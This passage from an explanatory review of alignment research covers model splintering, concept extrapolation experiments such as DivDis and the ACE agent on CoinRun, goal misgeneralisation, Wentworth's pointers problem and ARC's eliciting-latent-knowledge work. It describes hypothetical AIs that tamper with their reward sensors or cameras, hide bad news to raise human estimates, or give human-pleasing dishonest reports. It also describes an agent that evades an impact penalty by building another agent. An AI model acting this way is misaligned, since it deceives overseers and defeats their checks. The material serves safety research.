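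Armstrong's definition is narrower than Shah's summary, which describes splintering as a change from a coarse model to a finer one, so that one old situation corresponds to several new ones. The change from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation fits Shah's description, but it is only a refinement by Armstrong's definition, because a goal such as "keep the pressure below 20 atmospheres" means the same thing before and after. More knowledge can even remove a conflict between goals. Suppose an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker learned to enforce the law and to make people happy from examples in which only one of these was at stake. Those examples don't determine what it should do when the two conflict. If it then learns that its programmers approved of both, it could treat each as a case of what they approve of and use that to decide.

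The AI's own actions can also break a correlation. In training, the police AI enforces laws it cannot change. If it becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it could achieve perfect enforcement by having most laws repealed. Armstrong suggests extra caution in cases like this. The measure depends on what the AI can do, so it could rise as the AI becomes more powerful, even if nothing else changes.

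The same method could warn of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal or sensors. Armstrong imagines an AI that tracks five properties of each object and what its detectors report about each property. In training, the detectors are always right. Once the AI considers situations in which they are wrong, "count cubes" and "count reports of cubes" become conflicting interpretations of its goal, and the AI can ask which one its programmers meant.

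To detect splintering reliably, the AI must compare its current model with the one it had in training, not just with its most recent one. Armstrong shows why with an AI that at first sees colour but not shape. It learns to count red things in training, where all the red things are cubes. After training it encounters red eggs and blue cubes, but it still can't see shape, so there is only one natural way to extend its goal to them. By the time it learns to see shape, its goal already covers red eggs, so again there is only one natural way to extend it. Neither step splinters the goal. But comparing the latest model directly with the training model shows that the goal could mean counting red things or counting cubes, and these two readings disagree about many objects. The programmers may have wanted the AI to count cubes, and it settled on colour only because it left training before it learned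 to see shape.

Refactoring is transitive, meaning that a refactoring of a refactoring is itself a refactoring. Natural refactoring, in which each step has to be a simple continuation, may not be transitive, so a series of natural steps can end in a model that is not a natural refactoring of the first. The training model therefore gives Armstrong's agent a fixed point of comparison that it would otherwise lack.

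The AI can then detect splintering over features that neither it nor its programmers had noticed in training. Suppose it learns to tell which metal an object contains and finds that many rubes contain vanadium. If every rube in training contained palladium, the goal has splintered. Armstrong presents this as a way to detect that an AI is out of distribution, although Koen Holtman has objected that a system can go out of distribution without any change in its model. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI goes back over its training data to look for each new feature, so the check also depends on good records. If the AI had kept only photographs of the rubes, it would have to guess what metal was in them.

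Detecting that a model has splintered doesn't settle which reading of the goal is right. In *Disguised Queries*, the worker finds a blue, furry egg that contains palladium. It belongs in the rube bin, where the factory collects palladium, but someone predicting whether it glows in the dark should guess that it does, like a blegg. Whether the object "is" a rube depends on why someone is asking, and labels on ordinary rubes and bleggs contain no information about the reason.

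### What makes a refactoring natural

The bare definition of a refactoring allows absurd readings as well as the sensible ones so far. Suppose the AI has finished its training and meets one more rube, exactly like the others. "Count red things" is a refactoring of its goal, but so is "count red things except this one". The two treat the new rube differently, so the goal would splinter even though nothing interesting has happened. With 20 new rubes, there are about a million versions of "count red things", each with a different set of exceptions. The AI could even write an exception for anything that happens after today, so its goal would splinter as soon as it had to act beyond its training.

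Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which are simple to define in terms of the new model and approximately match the old reward wherever it applied. The goal splinters if two natural refactorings are not approximately equal. In his more formal version, a goal splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring. This includes a goal that has none, such as pleasing the ancestors' ghosts.

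He admits that the definition is full of caveats and vague terms. It does not specify how simple a natural refactoring has to be, or how close "approximately equal" is. He suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and splintering instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The tolerance for "approximately equal" matters because, with a billion ordinary rubes and one furry one, "count red things" and "count smooth things" give totals that differ by only one. Most people would not want an alarm for that.

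Simplicity is harder to pin down, because it depends on the language of the description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date and found green, and to other things if they are blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Defining "grue" in English requires mentioning a date, but so would defining "green" in a language that had "grue" and "bleen" as basic words. Armstrong makes a similar point about features. An AI could record how hot something is or how far its temperature is from the usual one, and an exception for unusual temperatures is much easier to state with the second feature.

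Mathematicians can partly answer this by measuring the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant. When an agent is making predictions, the constant matters less as observations accumulate, because they refute false hypotheses that started with too much probability. But the goal "count cubes" makes no prediction that a red egg could refute. Unless people label the new objects, nothing corrects an agent that starts with a poor measure of simplicity.

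An obvious choice is a language in which ordinary human concepts have short descriptions. *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* starts from the observation that people learn to get by in the world long before they learn formal reasoning. A language built on the concepts they acquire this way would make "red" simple and "grue" complicated. That would be sensible, but the definition of splintering would then depend on human judgements about which distinctions matter.

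Even with human concepts, the simplest reading of a goal isn't always the right one. If a factory keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors, a sorting robot should leave them alone. Its goal then needs an exception for two particular objects, and the definition is meant to exclude exceptions like that.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, pursues this problem using the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that gets longer nearly every day. Everything Filan has done so far is consistent with wanting a high bank balance, but also with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. He asks whether this means that models are always splintering. Armstrong says that it does, and that the set of possible extrapolations is always huge and growing. He adds that the set of useful and acceptable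 extrapolations does not grow.

Filan asks how an AI would tell which ones those are. One of Armstrong's answers is that strange exceptions tend to cancel out. There is no more reason to think that people will suddenly stop valuing human life than that they will suddenly value it twice as much, and the average of zero and two is one. Filan points out that one could also average a value with its exact opposite and get zero, leaving an AI that cares about nothing. Whether the exceptions cancel depends on the weights the AI gives them. Cancelling also helps less with detecting splintering than with choosing an action. If one candidate gives a huge bonus for some strange object and another gives an equally huge penalty, the average is unaffected, but the measure of splintering still registers a conflict.

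Armstrong could keep such candidates out by giving complicated ones very little weight, as his formula does, but he says in the interview that he doesn't want to rely too much on complexity. He puts more trust in what is known about human values. They don't usually reverse for no reason, and most people, if asked, would say they don't want their values to do so. Programmers could include this as evidence or write in a rule against sudden reversals. Armstrong accepts that such a rule would be a value judgement. He compares it to a filter that treats any list-style article as clickbait, whose programmers may not realise they have judged what is good for readers.

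This seems a reasonable way to build a detector, but it makes detection depend more on human values than the formulas imply. An AI would need some knowledge of what people care about to distinguish real conflicts between readings from the many trivial ones.

### Does the formalism do any work?

Armstrong later described his models as a category, a mathematical structure of objects and transformations that one can carry out in sequence. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* argues that he has not settled which transformations to allow, so there is little to prove about the models using category theory.

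Armstrong's basic rule applies when two models are compatible descriptions of the same world. If the old model gives some set of situations a probability of 0.3, the new model must give a total of at least 0.3 to all the situations compatible with them, and the same must hold in reverse. This works well when the new model only adds detail, but it does not allow the new model to correct the old one's probabilities. Armstrong tried several looser rules, but the critique finds that none of them captures the changes that matter. It suggests defining a transformation as a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover each model's own probabilities, but notes that this also has technical problems. With the right definition, mathematicians might be able to prove that a method of updating a model is safe, or that no method can be safe under certain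 conditions.

Armstrong lists similar faults in his slides. The category leaves out improvements to a model's probabilities, although he describes most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement. The formalism can describe almost any model, but he notes that such universality is easy to achieve and that transitions between models are still not easy to understand in it. In the AXRP interview, he says he built it mainly to be sure that any change of ontology could be written in one common form, and that he doesn't know whether it is useful except as a tool for thinking. He also warns that physics may be a misleading source of examples. Its older theories turned out to approximate simple underlying laws, so the right continuation already existed for physicists to find, but human values were not built to approximate anything.

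The measure of splintering is easier to use, since a programmer can calculate it for any list of candidate rewards. But it can't detect a conflict with a reward that isn't on the list. If the AI's list includes "count red things" and "count smooth things" but not "count cubes", the measure will show no conflict over a smooth red egg. Armstrong considers getting the right reward onto the list one of the bigger challenges, and he thinks most of the problem is solved once it is there.

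## Concept extrapolation and its experiments

An AI that detects a conflict between readings of its goal still has to find the reading its designers meant. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who together founded the company Aligned AI in Oxford, have worked on this problem. In their method for concept extrapolation, the AI first learns several readings of its goal that all fit the training data. It then looks for disagreements between these readings on unlabelled data from the new setting, meaning data without rewards or correct answers. Finally, it can choose one reading itself, ask a person to choose, or hedge by acting in a way that scores fairly well on all of them.

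An AI can't learn from unlabelled data which reading is right, but it can learn which differences between readings matter. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of images that each contain one handwritten digit above another. In training, each image has either two zeros and the label "zero" or two ones and the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could equally well use the upper left curve of the top zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. If the AI then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. It needs a different split if it sees digits cut in half and recombined. The AI still needs some preference for simple readings to exclude those with arbitrary exceptions.

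Armstrong hopes the same approach can recover much more important concepts. Suppose designers train an AI on videos of happy people. The goal "make videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly, but an AI that adopted it might fill the universe with such videos. The goal "make people happy" fits a little less well, since the data consist of videos. But an AI with a good model of the world should find the second goal easily, because happy people explain the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. If so, designers could convey much of what they mean by happiness through examples, without a complete definition. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he hasn't proved it.

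Armstrong also gives a historical example of successful extrapolation. The sentence "all men are created equal" led fairly directly to votes for women, although the men who wrote it did not intend this. One could object that people today call this a success because they hold the values it produced. Armstrong partly agrees, saying that what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgement, which an AI would also have to extrapolate.

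### Low impact and wireheading

Armstrong thinks that many proposals for making AI safe fail in the same way, so a solution to concept extrapolation would help with nearly all of them. One of his examples is low impact, the idea that an AI should do its task without large side effects or gains in power. A method called attainable utility preservation measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve a range of other goals, and penalises the agent for changing that ability. The measure follows power closely in ordinary situations, but Armstrong found one in which the agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent. The formula no longer matched the concept of power in that situation, just as "red" no longer identifies cubes when red eggs appear.

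Wireheading fits the same description. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI that is rewarded when a network of sensors reports less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Once the AI can interfere with the sensors, reducing carbon dioxide and reducing the sensor readings become different goals.

In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong extends the claim to off switches. He had worked for years on designs that make an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI won't stop anyone from pressing the button, but it has no reason to look after the button and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. The designers wanted an AI that respects the purpose of having an off switch, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can write a formula for this that covers every situation.

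This describes the failures convincingly, but it is less clear that they share a remedy. The carbon dioxide AI has two plausible readings to compare, and a person could easily say which one is right. But designers who want to limit an AI's power may have no good set of labelled examples to start from. Armstrong has also looked for a separate solution to wireheading. In the AXRP interview, he gave about 40% odds that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough for designers to rule it out directly.

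### Training classifiers to disagree

When several features fit the training data, a neural network usually learns only one, often the simplest. For example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain, and then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, because each tends to learn the same simple feature.

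Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a method called DivDis that trains a network to find different features. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can get all of them right by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises this sum:

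Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term is the labelled loss, where L(fᵢ) measures how badly head i predicts the labels in the training data, so every head has to fit them. The second term uses unlabelled data from the new setting and covers every pair of heads. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. The last term is optional. It keeps each head's overall mix of answers, p(ŷᵢ), close to an expected mix, p(y), which stops the head from giving the same answer to every new photograph. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc also used. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

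Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by the animal, each head's answer determines the other's, and their mutual information is one bit. If one classifies by the animal and the other by the background, their mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would work less well, because it would favour a second head that gave the opposite of the first head's answer on every new photograph while still using the same feature. DivDis penalises such a head because its mutual information with the first is one bit.

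DivDis then chooses a head. It ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree on them, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Labelling a single example, such as a cow in a desert, may be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested this on several sets of images in which a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly. In one, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They divided the test images into groups by bird and background, and scored each method on the group where it did worst. With two heads, DivDis scored 82.4%. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, and letting a person choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify by the bird. In tests of this kind, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two other methods that used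 128.

In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. On new combinations, existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got over 75% right. One label was enough to pick the better head. DivDis also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best other method.

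On a standard set of celebrity photographs, where the misleading feature predicted the labels only imperfectly, its worst-group score was 55.0%. A rival method beat this with 81.1% when its designers could use group labels to adjust its settings, but scored only 40.6% when they couldn't.

DivDis also needs unlabelled data in which the features no longer always occur together. If every new photograph still showed cows on grass and camels on sand, the heads could not become independent there without making mistakes. A weaker correlation also causes problems. If cows and camels are equally common and nine in ten of the new photographs still match the animal to its usual background, an animal head and a background head share about half a bit of information. The penalty then discourages this pair, which is the one we want, and may push the heads towards less natural features.

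Aligned AI also began with images, because they seemed easiest. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes its first version of the problem, in which all the lions in the training images are in deserts and all the huskies are in snow. The company also published a benchmark of faces. In training, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and other faces have the word "sad". The AI then sees smiling faces with "sad" on them and other faces with "happy", and has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words.

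A third test recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military system that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated these perfectly but failed on new photographs in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their algorithm used the new photographs, without labels, to find a second classifier that interpreted the original labels differently. A person could identify this second interpretation from just the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most: a tank that the first classifier had taken for a forest, and a forest that it had taken for a tank. Leask and colleagues say that the second classifier sorted the new photographs correctly, but they show only examples and give no accuracy figures.

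Armstrong uses these tests to develop a theory with systems that are safe to experiment on. He doesn't claim that a method for sorting photographs would align a powerful AI, and he would trust the theory with a more dangerous system only if it seemed solid in its own right.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

When an agent, rather than a classifier, picks the wrong feature, it may competently pursue the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly.

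In symbols, let R be the intended reward and R′ another reward, and let π^R be a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximises R. An agent with policy π misgeneralises its goal if

- π ≈ π^R ≈ π^R′ in the training environments
- π ≈ π^R′ but π ≉ π^R in the new ones.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters put it in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end.

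Even this agent's mistaken goal was hard to pin down. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" also coincide in training, so Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a wall it could walk through. It walked through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. Two parts of the agent had therefore extended the goal differently, with its actions fitting "go right" and its reward estimates fitting "go to the end wall".

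The same thing happened with other features. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

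Aligned AI tried its own method on the CoinRun problem. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right. They then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places. A simple baseline agent that always moved or jumped to the right came across the coin in more than half of the levels, so a score above 50% is weak evidence that an agent is trying to get the coin.

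Their third agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It learned from the same kind of training levels, with information about which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels without getting any rewards, moving mainly to the right, and kept the images from its first 50 time steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin.

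The experimenters then made two versions of the agent. The hedging agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, ACE could show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person would pick the image that showed the intended goal, giving the agent one bit of information. The agent then practised on the new levels for another 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

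| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right (baseline) | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, hedging | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one bit from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The agents' behaviour supports the scores. In one level, the standard agent jumps over the coin and then keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. In another, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stays at the left, apparently because it would have to get past the monsters to reach the end. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin, which ends the level, so it doesn't have to get past them.

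This is good evidence that an agent can find the intended reading from unrewarded experience. Armstrong and colleagues report that the ACE agent improved more than four-fold on the standard agent. This is true of the margin above the baseline, but the ACE agent got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the experiment doesn't show why. The comparison also didn't include an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would have given a useful upper limit. The paper gives a single score for each agent, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

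Letting a person choose between the candidates did about six percentage points better than hedging. More exploration could not have replaced the person's choice, because the new levels contained no rewards that would favour one candidate over the other. Armstrong and colleagues expected later versions to make the choice themselves. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that asking a person is a stopgap for current systems and that hedging is a placeholder for something better.

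Asking a person was also unusually easy here, because two pictures made the choice obvious. A more advanced AI might have two conflicting concepts that no person could recognise from pictures. It would have to explain the difference in words, and the person would depend on it to do so fairly.

A simpler remedy for CoinRun is to vary the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Their agent went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never found one in training. But a little variety isn't always enough, as Langosco and colleagues found when they trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of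 a maze. It kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

Varied training requires designers to know in advance what to vary and to supply rewards for the varied cases. Varying 2% of a training set of 100,000 levels would mean varying 2,000 levels, while ACE needed 50 levels without rewards, plus one answer from a person. Kahn (2023) reports in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* that Armstrong told *Fortune* he had seen good progress with half as many levels. The company wanted an AI to find the right goal the first time it meets something new.

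That aim matters because designers can't anticipate everything. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange its user's social life by booking restaurants. No one thought to include a pandemic in its training, so "book restaurants" and "book what the user prefers" led to the same behavior there. They also discuss an approach close to Armstrong's, in which an AI keeps every function that fits its training data and defers to people when those functions give different answers. They warn that this approach could make the AI too cautious or depend heavily on its prior.

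Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, but their evidence comes from only one game with two candidate goals. The 2023 paper calls ACE a proprietary algorithm and doesn't describe how it works, so other researchers could not use the paper to test it on other problems. Kahn reports that the company had applied for a patent.

### Value generalisation

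In August 2026 Armstrong began looking for people and money for a larger research programme and renamed the subject "value generalisation". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out the three-stage practical plan.

An AI would first learn to recognise when a situation differs from its training in a way that matters to its values. Next, it would learn to work out which values and concepts apply there. It could then ask people well-chosen questions, even if it could go no further. In the last stage, it would extend the values itself, criticise and improve its own decisions, and need less and less help. Armstrong thinks each stage would be worth having without the next, since an AI assistant that reliably stops before a serious mistake would already be a useful product.

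He argues that extending values is harder than extending factual concepts. When a factual concept stops being useful, scientists can drop it, as they dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new model predicts events well without it. Something in the new model has to take over the concept's role. To extend its values, the AI has to find new features that help it predict and act, as it would when learning facts, and also define a new utility function on them. With unlimited observation and computing power, it could in principle solve the factual problem, but extending its values would still involve moral choices.

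People do sometimes drop a value term, as they might drop the goal of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts when they learn that there are none. Armstrong's point holds if it means that a term's uselessness for prediction is not enough reason to drop it. The AI then also has to judge which terms to keep, such as suffering, and which to drop, such as ghosts.

In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong asks whether this research is safe, and his answers range from "not completely" to "not at all". His main worry is that it would make AIs more capable. To get from smiles to real happiness, for example, an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people report, and what could change those relationships. A method for doing that would be useful for understanding the world in general. It would also work on goals unrelated to human values, so an AI that could preserve the meaning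 of "reduce suffering" when its model changes could do the same for "get more computing power". Armstrong says he will look for a method that avoids this, but he isn't optimistic.

Armstrong still wants the research to happen soon. He believes that AIs could become very powerful without this ability but could not become aligned without it, so someone will have to develop it eventually, and it would be safer to do so while AIs are weaker and easier to correct. The argument relies on his claim that progress in values helps capabilities but progress in capabilities does little for values. If more capable AIs turned out to be much better at extending values, there would be less reason to accept the risk now. Armstrong replies that an AI may know what people would want without acting on it, and that designers need an explicit method they can build into its goals.

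He prefers a company to an academic project, partly because a company can keep dangerous results secret. An independent ethics board would own the company's inventions and could block their use. He sees weaknesses in this plan, because investors would expect profits and the board would have little real power if the staff could continue the work at another company. He suggests letting the board switch the company to safer products that would make money quickly, so that blocking a dangerous one would cost investors less.

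The programme's announcement contains no new experimental scores. Armstrong refers to Aligned AI's earlier work, including results on goal misgeneralisation that he believes no other approach has matched. He says it seems feasible to add early versions of the three stages to several kinds of AI. He also promises new benchmarks but warns that they are easy to misuse. For example, a large image model could probably pass the tank test today without extrapolating, because it has seen many tanks in all kinds of weather. He accepts that the case for the programme rests on a judgement that all these failures are one problem. Trying to solve it might show that they are separate problems.

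## The pointers problem and the search for concepts that translate

Aligned AI's methods let an AI choose between readings of its goal that it can already express in its features. But the latent variables that people care about may match nothing in the AI's model. John Wentworth called this the pointers problem in 2020, borrowing the name from Demski. Solving it requires finding which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the ones a person cares about, and defining "correspond" precisely enough to use in an AI's objective. At the time, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

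### Caring about things one never observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country the person knows little about. They would much prefer a similar world without the genocide, but the pictures don't show it, so they rank the two worlds about equally. A few other pictures happen to show mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

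It seems obvious that the AI should aim at what is really happening and not at the person's impression of it, but it is unclear how to do this when the person cares about something that doesn't exist. For example, the person might want ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied by a false belief that they are.

Wentworth traces both difficulties to the fact that what a person wants depends on variables in their own model of the world. He represents the person as an ideal agent whose model is a network of variables X and their effects on one another. The agent takes the action that maximises E[u(X)], where u is its utility function and E is the average over the possible values of X, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Most of these variables, such as trees and other people, are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. An AI that aims at E[u(X)]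 is aiming at the person's estimate, which it can raise by hiding bad news. If it aims at u(X) instead, it needs the true value of X, and some variables may have no true value outside the person's model.

Someone can care about a variable and never learn its value. Wentworth gives the example of paying a company to etch one's name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. The customer would be upset if the company left the name off, but might never find out. People can even care about variables they never think about. If the utility function u is a sum with one term for each person's happiness, and a decision affects only one person, the agent needs to compare only that person's term across the options. It can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it.

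An AI therefore can't learn from someone's choices how they value the happiness of people they can't affect, even if that person is perfectly rational. An AI that could affect many more people than its user can would need this information.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't solve the problem. The person would have to foresee the effects of each action, have an accurate model of the world and be able to describe the action in that model. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, could not have described genetic engineering in their model. It's also unclear what accuracy means here. We usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, but the person's model has to be right about latent variables, some of which may not exist.

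The AI then faces a dilemma. It can use the human's model, repeating the human's mistakes and predicting badly, or use its own, which predicts well but may have no inputs for u. Better engineering can't remove the dilemma, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose the human's. Kosoy and Demski both try to avoid it, Kosoy with a fixed base model and Demski with a proposal to track what people care about by their own standards. Kosoy also points out that the problem is close to de Blanc's, except that the two models belong to a person and an AI instead of being one agent's old and new models.

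Some latent variables, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines, probably have no referent. Trees are different, because they are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. For concepts of this kind, a correspondence should exist, and the remaining difficulty is to get an AI to use it. (Richard Ngo has objected that language already supplies the pointer.)

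### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned a related problem into a question about how to train a neural network. It describes an AI that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which uses recent camera footage and a possible plan to predict the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for plans they would approve. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to understand. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good.

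The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a reporter to the network, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People could train it on cases they understand, such as a weak AI tampering with a camera in an obvious way, and hope that it also answers honestly when the tampering is too subtle for them to notice.

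Two quite different reporters would do well in this training, which the report calls the direct translator and the human simulator. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator uses those variables to find where the diamond is, then picks the human category that matches. The human simulator looks only at the plan and the footage and works out what a person would conclude from them.

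The translator and the simulator both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same error on the training data. When a robber steals the diamond undetectably, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel even one training example, the simulator has lower training error because it copies the mistake.

These are two readings of a goal in Armstrong's sense. In CoinRun, one answer from a person was enough to choose between "get the coin" and "go right". Here, the readings differ only in cases where people would give the wrong answer, so asking people about those cases would favour the simulator.

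Christiano and colleagues looked for some other feature of the translator that training could reward. They worked as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it could fail. Several proposals failed in this way:

| Training penalises reporters that | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| are complicated | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's model is so large that translating from it is more complicated than imitating a person |
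| use a lot of computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating a person is cheap enough on the training questions |
| depend on late steps in the predictor's computation | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage | The predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what happens |
| work with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can recognise the right predictor and answer with nonsense if it has a different one |

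The third proposal fails when a careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can detect it. At that point, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore stop early if it answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. The penalty favours this reporter over an honest one.

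The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a prize competition for further ideas. One proposal was to reward a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a dishonest reporter that would still get this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the footage.

Another approach is to compare a reporter's answers across many similar cases. If it reports obvious tampering but does not report hidden tampering in a nearly identical case, people might realise that it is imitating them. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising, but a dishonest reporter could also learn to keep its answers consistent.

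These counterexamples are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. They describe networks that someone could conceivably train, but ARC does not claim that ordinary training would produce them. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejected any method with a plausible failure. A less cautious designer might accept a method that favours the translator in most networks.

Christiano and colleagues also warned in the report that an AI's model could differ from ours more than the diamond example suggests. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society using principles that don't refer to individual beliefs. They worried most about messy differences that fit neither description, like the parts of a language model's computation that no one can interpret. They were unsure whether the mismatch between models made up 50% or only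 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting an honest reporter.

### What happened to the search for an honest reporter

In 2021, the three authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on a different problem, which one of its researchers describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The aim is to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its weights, without assuming that it will behave in new cases as it did in tested ones. Designers could then estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe, even if it had never caused one in a test, and train it until the estimate was low enough.

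The researchers have had some success with simple networks. For one type, they can estimate the average output on random inputs more efficiently than by running the network on many samples, at least when the weights are also random. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researchers do not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use that structure in their estimates.

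Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of this plan closest to the SmartVault, would test whether an output looks good for the right reasons. It might distinguish footage of a real diamond from footage of a picture placed in front of the camera. According to the account, nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Its author calls the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. That question includes the technical problem of distinguishing an AI that makes the world better from one that only makes its user think it has, which is the problem in Wentworth's genocide example.

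*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares simpler ways of getting true answers from language models to questions that people can't check. Like ARC's first proposal, some methods train on easy questions in the hope that the results carry over to hard ones. Others use no labels and search the network for a feature that behaves as truth should. One of these looks for a feature that gives opposite scores to "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question.

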